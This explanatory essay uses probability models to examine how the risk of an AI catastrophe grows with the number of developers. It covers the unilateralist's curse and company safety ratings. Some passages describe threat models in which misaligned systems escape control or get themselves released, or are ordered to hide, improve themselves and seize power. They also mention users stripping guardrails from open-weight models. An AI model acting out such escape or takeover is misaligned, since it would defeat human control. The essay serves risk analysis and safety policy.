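# How the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on the number of developers

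## The question and the simplest model

General AI is an artificial intelligence system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers warn that it could cause a catastrophe if it pursued the wrong goals or if its owners used it recklessly. Critch and Krueger (2020) pointed out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that most technical research on this danger has looked at one system and the people in charge of it. A developer is any actor able to build and deploy general AI, whether a large company, a state or a small group. If there are many developers, how likely is it that at least one of them causes a catastrophe?

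Some writers hold that every added developer adds risk. Others stress that good intentions do not prevent a mistaken deployment, that competition makes developers less careful, or that developers who rely on the same methods will tend to fail together. Still others argue that several developers are safer than one because they can keep each other in check. A short formula from probability theory is a useful starting point, because most of these disagreements are about whether one of its assumptions holds.

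### What it means for one developer to fail

A failure occurs when one developer deploys a misaligned or recklessly used system that could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast AI development should go, a more capable system is more likely to pursue such goals and better able to escape control.

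Writers define "catastrophe" differently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines it as the death of at least 100 million people, or something of comparable moral weight. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not kill anyone at first. Critch and Krueger consider only human extinction. The formula works with any of these definitions, but one author's probability of extinction is not comparable with another's probability of loss of control.

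Critch and Krueger also sort the ways a single team can go wrong according to what the team knew and wanted. The team may not recognise how powerful its system is. It may understand the system's power but misjudge its goals. It may understand both but lose control of the system through an accident, a theft, or the system getting itself released. Or it may deploy the system on purpose, out of indifference, malice or moral confusion.

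The per-developer risk, p, is the probability that a given developer fails in any of these ways over the period considered. A developer with four independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.25%, would have a p of just under 1%. *Against racing to AGI* applies the same reasoning to AI as a whole, where several independent risks make a catastrophe more probable than any one of them would alone.

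### Why a few developers could become many

Few actors can currently build the most capable AI systems. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, covers the computing capacity of five of the top developers. Cost largely explains why there are so few such actors. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, the cost of a frontier training run more than triples each year.

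The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall to better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Its example is GPT-3, a language model that cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. By 2022 another firm, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that cost. By 2024, according to an estimate in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3.

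How quickly the price falls is uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with improvements in chips, the tenfold figure would make a given capability about 15 times cheaper each year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 million in about two and a half years, or in a little over six years at the slow end of the range. These figures illustrate the trend and are not forecasts.

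These figures may apply less well to small actors. Much of the saving may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of that data comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, so someone has to pay for the large model first. Some algorithms also bring their full benefit only with more computation than a small group can afford. The figures also all concern language models. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces a revised series of essays on AI modelled on the brain, holds that language models are not general AI and that large gaps remain in their ability to plan and act alone over long periods. If general AI needs a different kind of algorithm, it could cost far more or far less than the trend implies.

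A group can obtain a powerful AI system without training one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to reach scores that proprietary ones had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Critch and Krueger expected incentives alone to cause a similar spread of powerful systems. Once one group can use such a system effectively, its creators have reason to sell copies, outsiders to seek a share of control, and rival groups to replicate it.

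The aggregate risk depends on how many actors can reach the level of capability at which a failure could cause a catastrophe. If that level stays fixed while the price of reaching it falls, more actors can reach it, even if the leaders remain few and small groups never catch up with them.

### Deriving the formula

If one developer has probability p of failing during the period, its probability of not failing is 1 − p. When p is 1%, that is 99%.

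Suppose a second developer has the same p and the two failures are independent, meaning that learning that one developer had failed would not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that neither fails is (1 − p) × (1 − p). If p is 1%, this is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Each additional developer multiplies this probability by another 1 − p, so the probability that none of n developers fails is (1 − p)^n.

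Either no developer fails or at least one does, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If any failure is enough to bring about the catastrophe, the aggregate risk P, which is the probability that at least one of the n developers causes a catastrophe, is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives P for a few illustrative values of p and n. None of the numbers is an estimate of the risk from any real developer.

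| Number of developers (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of developers at first, then more slowly. With ten developers at 1% each, P is 9.6%, close to ten times 1%. With a hundred developers at 1% each, there is one failure on average, but P is only 63% because sometimes two or more developers fail, and further failures add nothing to P once the first has caused the catastrophe. The probability of no failure is about 37%, of exactly one about 37%, and of two or more about 26%.

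The formula also works backwards. To hold the aggregate risk at a chosen P, each developer's risk must be no higher than

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the total risk P is to stay at or below 10%, the risk p from each developer can be at most about 1% with ten developers, 0.1% with 100, and 0.01% with 1,000. Keeping the total risk constant therefore requires a tenfold cut in p for every tenfold increase in the number of developers.

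Risk grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of developers. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula for any technology that lets its holders end civilization. If p is the risk per developer per year, the probability that n developers get through y years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^(n × y), so ten developers over ten years carry the same risk as 100 developers over one. Sotos also showed that the probability of a catastrophe reaches 50% after about 0.7 / (n × p) years. At 0.1% a year, that is 70 years for ten developers and about eight months for 1,000.

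Sotos counted only actors who have everything they need to carry out the act. By that rule, the number for nuclear weapons was about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. For general AI, n is likewise the number of actors who can build and deploy a system, not the number who understand how one works.

Some authors prefer to use a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The hazards of independent developers also add up, so ten developers with a hazard of 0.001 a month each would produce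 the same 11% over a year.

### Four assumptions

The formula gives every developer the same p for convenience. If some developers are more careful than others, one can multiply their separate chances of not failing instead. Four other assumptions matter more. Sotos stated close equivalents of them, including that actors are independent, that the first trigger ends everything, and that near misses have no effect.

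- Failures are independent. This is what allows the multiplication. The view that developers fail together denies it, on the ground that a flaw in a method they all use could cause a shared failure.

- The per-developer risk does not depend on the number of developers. The tenth developer to arrive leaves the other nine exactly as careful as they were. The view that competition makes every developer less careful turns on this assumption, as does the dispute over whether competing developers restrain themselves.

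- One failure is enough. The formula has no place for a failure that other developers, or governments, stop before it becomes a catastrophe. The view that several developers are safer than one depends largely on the hope that they could do so.

- Nobody learns from earlier failures. Each developer's p stays the same whatever has happened to the others. Whether this is realistic depends on whether the first serious failure would be final, since only survivors can learn.

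A scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives an idea of how much p might vary with circumstances. It has three frontier companies and takes its main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if the companies go through a period of very rapid AI progress at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper presents these numbers as illustrative inputs, not estimates. For three equal and independent companies, they would correspond to a p of about 37% at full speed and 16% under the cap. Both cases have three companies, so the whole difference comes from how the companies behave, and a formula with a fixed p cannot explain that behaviour.

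### A catastrophe with no single developer behind it

Even if all four assumptions hold, the formula covers only catastrophes that result from some developer's failure. Critch and Krueger describe a category it omits, which they call uncoordinated development. They are concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that, once deployed, would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and that no group of people could then stop.

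In their example, Group A deploys a powerful system to manage an online service for machine-learning development. The system lacks some key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody has tried to make the combined system safe, since nobody set out to build it. Critch and Krueger think such a system is relatively likely to be misaligned, because humans could not survive most of the ways it could transform the Earth.

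It is hard to say which group failed. Group A's system was not dangerous by itself when deployed, and Group B deployed no system. An assessor who examined each group separately could reasonably have estimated p near zero for both, and the formula would then have given a P near zero too. Critch and Krueger compare the situation to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic incentives and the harm comes from their combined emissions. They propose assessing publicly available algorithms and hardware for what they could produce together.

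The number of such combinations may also grow faster than the number of developers. Ten developers form 45 pairs, and 100 developers form 4,950. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this way. The total risk would be about 0.05% for ten developers and nearly 5% for 100, even if no developer could cause one alone.

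## The view that every added developer adds risk

The simplest model gave every developer the same risk of failing. If the risks differ but failures are still independent, the aggregate risk comes from multiplying each developer's own probability of not failing:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first developer's risk, p₂ the second's, and so on. A newcomer with risk p raises the total risk P by (1 − P) × p, so its arrival makes a catastrophe more likely unless the newcomer is perfectly safe or a catastrophe is already certain. Writers who stress this point usually also expect less careful developers to join in as general AI becomes cheaper to build, until the least careful ones determine whether a catastrophe happens.

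### How careless developers dominate the total

Suppose, for illustration, that five careful developers each have a 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is about 2.5%. If fifty careless developers with a 5% risk each join them, the combined risk rises to about 92%.

If the original five developers became perfectly safe or stopped work, P would fall only from 92.5% to 92.3%. Halving the risk of every careless developer would lower P to about 72%. Even one newcomer can greatly increase the risk: adding just one developer with a 20% risk to the original five would raise P from 2.5% to 22%.

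Known differences between developers also raise P when the average risk stays the same. Two developers with a 10% risk each give an aggregate risk of 19%, while one at 0% and one at 20% give 20%. The first figure is lower because there is a 1% chance that both developers fail, and the second failure adds nothing to P. This overlap can't occur when one developer has no risk. The effect is modest even in larger groups. Ten developers at 10% each give 65%, while five at 0% and five at 20% give 67%. Careless newcomers therefore raise P mainly by adding their own risk to the total.

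The rule does not apply when developers share a risk of uncertain size. If two developers had the same risk, equally likely to be 0% or 20%, P would be 18%, compared with 19% if each had a known risk of 10%.

### Why careless developers might become numerous

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal considers what would happen if a very large number of people could build unsafe general AI before anyone could build a safe version. Bergal thinks this is most likely if safe general AI is considerably harder to build than the unsafe kind, and if progress depends more on software than on computing power. It also becomes more likely if individuals' computing power grows quickly while unsafe general AI needs only a straightforward extension of existing techniques. Finally, it is more likely if organisations are bad at keeping software secret, either because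 their security is weak or because outsiders are willing even to extort it from researchers.

Bergal extrapolated from the state of machine learning at the time. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams followed close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers expected to publish their work, and an organisation that became secretive risked losing recruits. Bergal offered the scenario tentatively and suggested serious investment in information security as one way to make it less likely.

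Some of these conditions fit the present better than others. The computation used to train frontier models is still growing fast, so hardware constrains progress at the frontier, although the price of matching an older model keeps falling. The evidence on secrecy supports Bergal. A study summarised in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights.

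One reader of Bergal's essay suggested that each actor able to build misaligned general AI might have a 1% chance of doing so. At that rate, it would take about 100 such actors before one was expected to build it, and the aggregate risk would by then be 63%. Another reader thought 1% was too optimistic after speaking to two people who wanted to build general AI. One considered it morally good for AI to increase the complexity of the universe, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies" to build it. Two conversations are weak evidence, and the reader accepted that these two people were probably unrepresentative.

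The number of developers would matter less if safe systems could reliably stop dangerous ones. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that in many scenarios they could not. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust even a well-behaved system with the power it would need, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building general AI or relying on friendly systems that do not accept human correction, were drastic, and Byrnes thought people were unlikely to carry them out.

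In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that general AI will come from a new kind of algorithm that learns much as the human brain does. Byrnes guesses that such a system could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, so tens of thousands of actors around the world could build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans in essentially every field. To keep the total risk from 10,000 developers at or below 10%, each developer's risk would have to be about one in 100,000. Governments would gain little by monitoring every giant data centre, because developers would not need one to build superintelligence.

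The estimate depends on Byrnes's view of what the brain computes, and no one has trained a system that works that way. Byrnes also says that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. If they are right, the number of capable developers depends on the cost trends for language models, which suggest that the capability will spread more slowly.

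Byrnes (2026), in an interview with the podcast *Doom Debates*, said his main concern was that the new kind of AI would have a very different disposition from today's. He also mentioned bad or careless actors and competitive races. If the AI's disposition is that different, p could be high even for a careful developer, and a catastrophe would not require thousands of developers. For illustration, three developers with a risk of 50% each would give an aggregate risk of 87.5%.

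The argument can hold even if misalignment is solved. The first general AI systems may follow their owners' orders. If the first owners cannot or will not stop others from building such systems, the number of owners will grow. Eventually one of them may order a system to hide, improve itself and seize power, and whoever does this first may win. Alignment would then remove only the accidental part of p. If the remaining, deliberate part were 0.1%, the total risk from 1,000 owners would still be 63%. A handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, as nine nuclear-armed states have so far, but each new owner raises the chance that someone will strike first.

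This argument has some internal tension. If one system could defeat all the others by striking first, the owner of an earlier system could presumably have used the same advantage to stop rivals from building theirs. The usual answer is that an early owner might hold back despite having the means, because stopping every rival could require sabotage and constant surveillance, and could set off a nuclear war.

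### How far developers differ in practice

If all developers were about equally careful, the risk would depend on how many there were but not on which companies they were. Independent ratings suggest large differences between companies, at least in what they publish and promise.

The newest ratings of companies are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very powerful systems. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are their published policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic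 risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Overall score, Future of Life Institute (maximum 4.3) | Grade for existential safety, Future of Life Institute | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | D | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | F | 21% |
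| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | No framework |

Stelling and colleagues also scored seven companies that the index does not cover, from G42 at 24% to Cohere at 8%. The median score of all twelve companies was 18%. They disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

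According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' frameworks also differ in their thresholds for action, how often models are tested, and the margin left between a test result and the danger level. Some companies commit to deleting a model's weights in an emergency, while others would only pause development.

The leaders do not score well in absolute terms. The best grade for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached agreed danger lines. Developers may therefore range from mediocre to poor on safety, rather than splitting into five careful ones and fifty careless ones.

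None of these scores can be used as p, because nobody has shown how either measure relates to the probability of a catastrophe. A company with twice another's score need not have half the risk. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot check whether companies' reports are true, so a low grade can reflect either poor practice or secrecy. The institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, and it warned that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

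A published framework is weaker evidence still, because Stelling and colleagues scored only whether commitments were present, not their quality or whether the company kept them. A company could set its danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. They note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

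Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that rates individual models by combining five evaluations of how reliably they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The first version does not cover deception or model theft, which are left for later. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still pursue goals its developers did not intend.

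These ratings also all focus on companies that are already known. DeepSeek was outside the top ten for capability when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies, and the institute kept it only because of its sustained investment. Neither company rating covers a government project or a small group working in private. The view that the least careful developers decide the outcome is largely about such actors, so there is the least evidence about the developers who matter most to it.

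### Whether late entrants matter

Developers who arrive late may be too weak to make a difference. A reader of Bergal's essay pointed out that before many people can build general AI, a few will be able to, and one of them probably will. After that, the reader expected things to get much better or much worse very quickly.

If that is right, the formula is wrong, because only the developer who gets there first matters. P is then an average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of being first. In the example with five careful and fifty careless developers, the formula gave a P of 92%. The weighted average would be about 4.6% if all 55 were equally likely to be first, and just under 1% if there were a 90% chance that one of the careful five was first.

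The objection depends on the first system determining the outcome for everyone else. But in a case Bergal describes, someone builds safe general AI first, and that system cannot protect the world from an unsafe one built soon afterwards. Late entrants would then add risk once their systems were capable enough for a failure to be dangerous, even if they were far behind the leader. The leader's advantage would help only if the leader could stop them.

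Weaker systems may also matter because there could be so many of them. Another reader imagined one system that costs $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly weaker ones that cost $100 million each, and a million even weaker ones that cost $10,000 each. Together, the weaker systems would be more powerful than the strongest one. The reader added that this could change if deployment were cheap, because there would then be many copies of the best system and who used them would matter a great deal.

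Many developers could also gain the ability almost at once. The reader who raised the objection accepted that this could happen if cheap hardware was already widespread when the method leaked, or if a ban on research held for some time and then broke down. Byrnes's prediction resembles the first case, since he expects the new kind of AI to go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. But *Foom & Doom 1* also argues that a superintelligent system could probably crush or absorb all its competitors if it chose to. That fits the weighted average better than the formula, because the developers' separate risks would not accumulate. Having tens of thousands of potential developers would still matter, because nobody could control which of them came first.

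Another reason for optimism is that newcomers may be able to use safety methods already known to work. Leading developers publish some of their safety research, and a newcomer could apply it without repeating the failed experiments. In the most favourable case, a newcomer would be about as safe as the leaders.

Companies have so far done poorly at copying each other's safety practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%. That is three times the median, and no company came close to it. But these provisions are written commitments, and it may be easier for engineers to adopt a technical method than for a board to adopt an independent audit.

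Developers can also remove safety measures they inherit. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* argues that once a model is widely available, anyone can remove its guardrails with the same training process that put them in. Users created "uncensored" versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models shortly after each release. This is good evidence about deliberate misuse, since these guardrails mostly stop a model from helping with harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about misalignment, because a user who wants an obedient system has no reason to remove whatever keeps it obedient.

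The risk from added developers therefore depends largely on Bergal's first condition, that safe general AI is considerably harder to build than unsafe general AI. If safety methods took little time and money, or made systems more useful, even careless developers would have reason to adopt them. But a flaw in a method that everyone copied could then affect them all. If the methods were slow and expensive, developers with the least money and time would be the most likely to skip them. And if Byrnes is right that general AI will need a new kind of algorithm, methods that work on language models may not work on it.

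### Fewer developers or more careful ones

Under the formula, reducing either the number of developers, n, or the risk from each, p, lowers the aggregate risk, P. When n × p is small, P is close to n × p, so halving either n or p roughly halves P. When n × p is large, halving either lowers P by a much smaller proportion. The risks in the table are again illustrations.

| Starting point | Aggregate risk | With half as many developers | With half the risk from each |
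|---|---|---|---|
| 10 developers at 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 developers at 5% | 40.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% |
| 100 developers at 5% | 99.4% | 92.3% | 92.0% |

Halving each developer's risk always lowers the total risk slightly more than halving the number of developers. Two developers with a risk of p/2 each will sometimes both fail, so their combined risk is slightly lower than that of one developer with a risk of p. The difference is too small to guide policy. Which remedy is feasible and how far it can be taken matter more.

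With 100 developers at 5% risk each, halving either the number of developers or the risk per developer lowers P only slightly, but it makes the next halving more effective. Halving both brings P down to about 72%. To reach 10%, the world would have to cut each developer's risk almost fiftyfold, or cut the number of developers from 100 to two. A government that judged each measure by its immediate effect on P might reject every step of a programme that would work as a whole.

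Limiting the number of developers and reducing p are both easier early on. The better security and secrecy that Bergal proposes can keep the number of developers low only until the methods have spread. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes is pessimistic even about that, because the researchers he worries about work with small experimental models and publish their results and code freely. He thinks it is more useful to do technical work on alignment long before the new kind of AI looks important. That work would reduce p, but only for developers who choose to use it.

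When some developers are riskier than others, a measure's effect also depends on which developers it reaches. If a rule cut the number of careless developers in the earlier example from 50 to 25, P would fall from 92.5% to about 73%. A voluntary pause that only the five careful developers observed would remove a fifth as many developers and lower P by about 0.2 percentage points.

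## The view that good intentions are not enough: the unilateralist's curse

A growing number of developers is a reason to worry even if the newcomers are careful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argued that even people who want only the common good will take a harmful action too often if any one of them can take it alone. People judge imperfectly, and the action will be taken if just one of them is too optimistic about it. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

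One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Developers of general AI could end up in a similar position, each having to judge whether deploying its finished system would do more good than harm. If deploying would do more harm, the world avoids that harm only if every developer judges correctly.

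### The model

Suppose N agents, meaning people or organisations, can each take the same action. The action has a true value V* for the common good, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. No agent knows V*, so each estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no agent is biased towards or against acting.

When V* is negative, an agent acts by mistake only if its error is larger than −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One agent then acts wrongly with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and none of the N agents acts with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one acts is

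P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the formula from the simplest model, except that p is now the probability of an honest misjudgement.

Bostrom and colleagues considered the case where V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly rises to 29% with two agents and 58% with five. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four agents, though the exact figure is 49.9%.

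The table extends the example to other values and group sizes. The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI.

| True value V* | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

For a given number of agents, the risk depends only on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors. If the errors were twice as large, agents would mistake an action with a value of −2 for a beneficial one as often as they do an action with a value of −1 in the table, and the risk from five agents would rise from 11% to 58%. Armstrong (2016) pointed out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that very rare disasters leave little data. Estimates of such risks therefore depend heavily on each person's theory and differ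 widely. A catastrophe caused by general AI would be an extreme case, since there is no past example.

Having more agents helps when the action is beneficial. If V* is +1, a single agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but all five hold back only about 0.01% of the time. So a world with many developers is very unlikely to miss out on a good system.

### Why the most optimistic agent decides

The name comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. Several bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is too high by 1.16 on average, and the highest of 20 by 1.87. An overconfident bidder loses only their own money, but a unilateralist who makes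 the same mistake harms everyone.

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. With five agents and a V* of −1, a majority would wrongly approve the action 3% of the time, compared with 58% when any one of them could act alone. The difference comes entirely from the decision rule, because the agents and their evidence are the same in both cases.

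### Sharing evidence and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse.

The most direct method is for agents to share their evidence before they decide. If the five agents averaged their estimates, they would wrongly approve an action with a value of −1 only 1.3% of the time. But the agents may not know who the others are, and people with the same facts often still disagree. Sharing information can also sometimes be dangerous, because a developer that explained its system in enough detail for rivals to judge its safety might also help them build one.

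An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably all judged the action harmful. The agent should therefore judge the action's value assuming that its own estimate is the highest in the group. Rational bidders at an auction make the same correction when they offer less than they think an item is worth.

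In practice, this means acting only when the estimate is well above zero. Assuming that true values vary around zero as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. With four agents and a V* of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of a mistake from 50% to 9%. However, the group would then miss an action with a value of +1 about 6% of the time instead of almost never. If the worst outcomes of AI are far larger in magnitude than the best ones, the best threshold would presumably be higher.

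The threshold protects the group only if everyone uses it. With five agents using a threshold of 1, at least one would take an action with a value of −1 about 11% of the time. If one of them went back to a threshold of zero, this would rise to 23%. AI companies' safety frameworks already differ in their thresholds for action.

### How far rational caution goes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* doubts that real people can do these calculations. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful and works out what fully rational agents would do. Its example is a group of scientists who could each publish a risky paper.

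Suppose that there are five scientists, that the paper is as likely to be good as bad, and that each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time and acts on it. A scientist with a favourable impression can reason that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean that they all had unfavourable impressions. Given one favourable and four unfavourable impressions, the probability that the paper is good is 1 in 28. She should therefore stay silent, so it cannot be rational for everyone to act on their own impression.

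But if everyone stays silent whatever they think, she can learn nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own impression. One solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. In the essay's example of 15 equally accurate scientists, each would do so with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper would then appear about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acted on their own impression. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

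The mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty, and a juror who reasons this way may set aside her own doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a larger jury may therefore be more likely to convict an innocent person under the unanimity rule. Rational agents can thus avoid a near-certain mistake, but they still make many mistakes without a vote or a discussion.

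Experiments suggest that people make only part of the correction. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including hypothetical scenarios for AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers, and games for laypeople. Participants often acted when acting looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made some of them hold back. This reluctance was usually too weak to keep people from acting too often, but it reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

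That exception is encouraging for general AI while few developers can build it, but less so if their number grows. In one of the games, a group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B, and each member had a private clue of known reliability. In *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this game, Baldava fitted simple curves to the players' choices. In these curves, for a prize of one cent, the clue reliability at which players insist on box B rises from about 76% in a group of three to 77% in a group of 40, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to 96%. Players in the smallest groups were about right, and those in larger groups were much too willing to insist on box B. A prize of one dollar raised their threshold by only about four percentage points.

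### Letting someone else decide

Agents can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a group or an institution. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people act, cuts the probability of a mistake from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single agent. A vote reduces it further, and an agent who cannot organise one can act on the result they would expect.

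Scientists did something like this in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genetic material from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The unilateralist's curse is harder to prevent in AI in several respects. When no international rule exists, obeying national law only moves the problem from developers to governments, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow the action. An agreement may also leave someone out. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project with worldwide consequences, where four agree to be bound by a vote and the fifth does not. Even if the four never acted, the fifth, following its own judgement,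 would still take an action with a value of −1 about 16% of the time.

A vote among AI developers would also be biased towards deployment from the start. Some people who judge an action harmful never acquire the means to take it. Researchers who think general AI is too dangerous to build would therefore have no vote, and neither would the billions of people affected. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge, but do not choose between these options.

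*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, adds the political worry that helping powerful groups coordinate may make them more powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. Leading AI companies that learned to hold back together could use the same channels to agree on prices or shut out competitors.

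### When developers make the same mistake

The 58% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. AI developers read much of the same research and hire from the same small pool of experts, so they may well misjudge a system's safety in the same way. A flaw in a common method could also make their systems fail together, but that is a separate risk because it doesn't depend on what the developers believe about the systems.

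Suppose that half of the variance in each agent's error is common to all five and the other half is individual. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the agents now tend to make mistakes together. With a V* of −1, the probability that at least one agent acts falls from 58% to about 41%. The table shows the results under other decision rules, with the middle column calculated by numerical integration.

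| How five agents decide when V* = −1 | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent can act alone | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| One chosen agent decides | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Average of all estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

Shared error makes acting alone less dangerous, but it also removes most of the benefit of consulting others. If the errors are identical, five developers are no better and no worse than one. Shared error also makes the number of agents matter less. With 20 agents and half the variance shared, P is about 65%, compared with 97% when the errors are independent.

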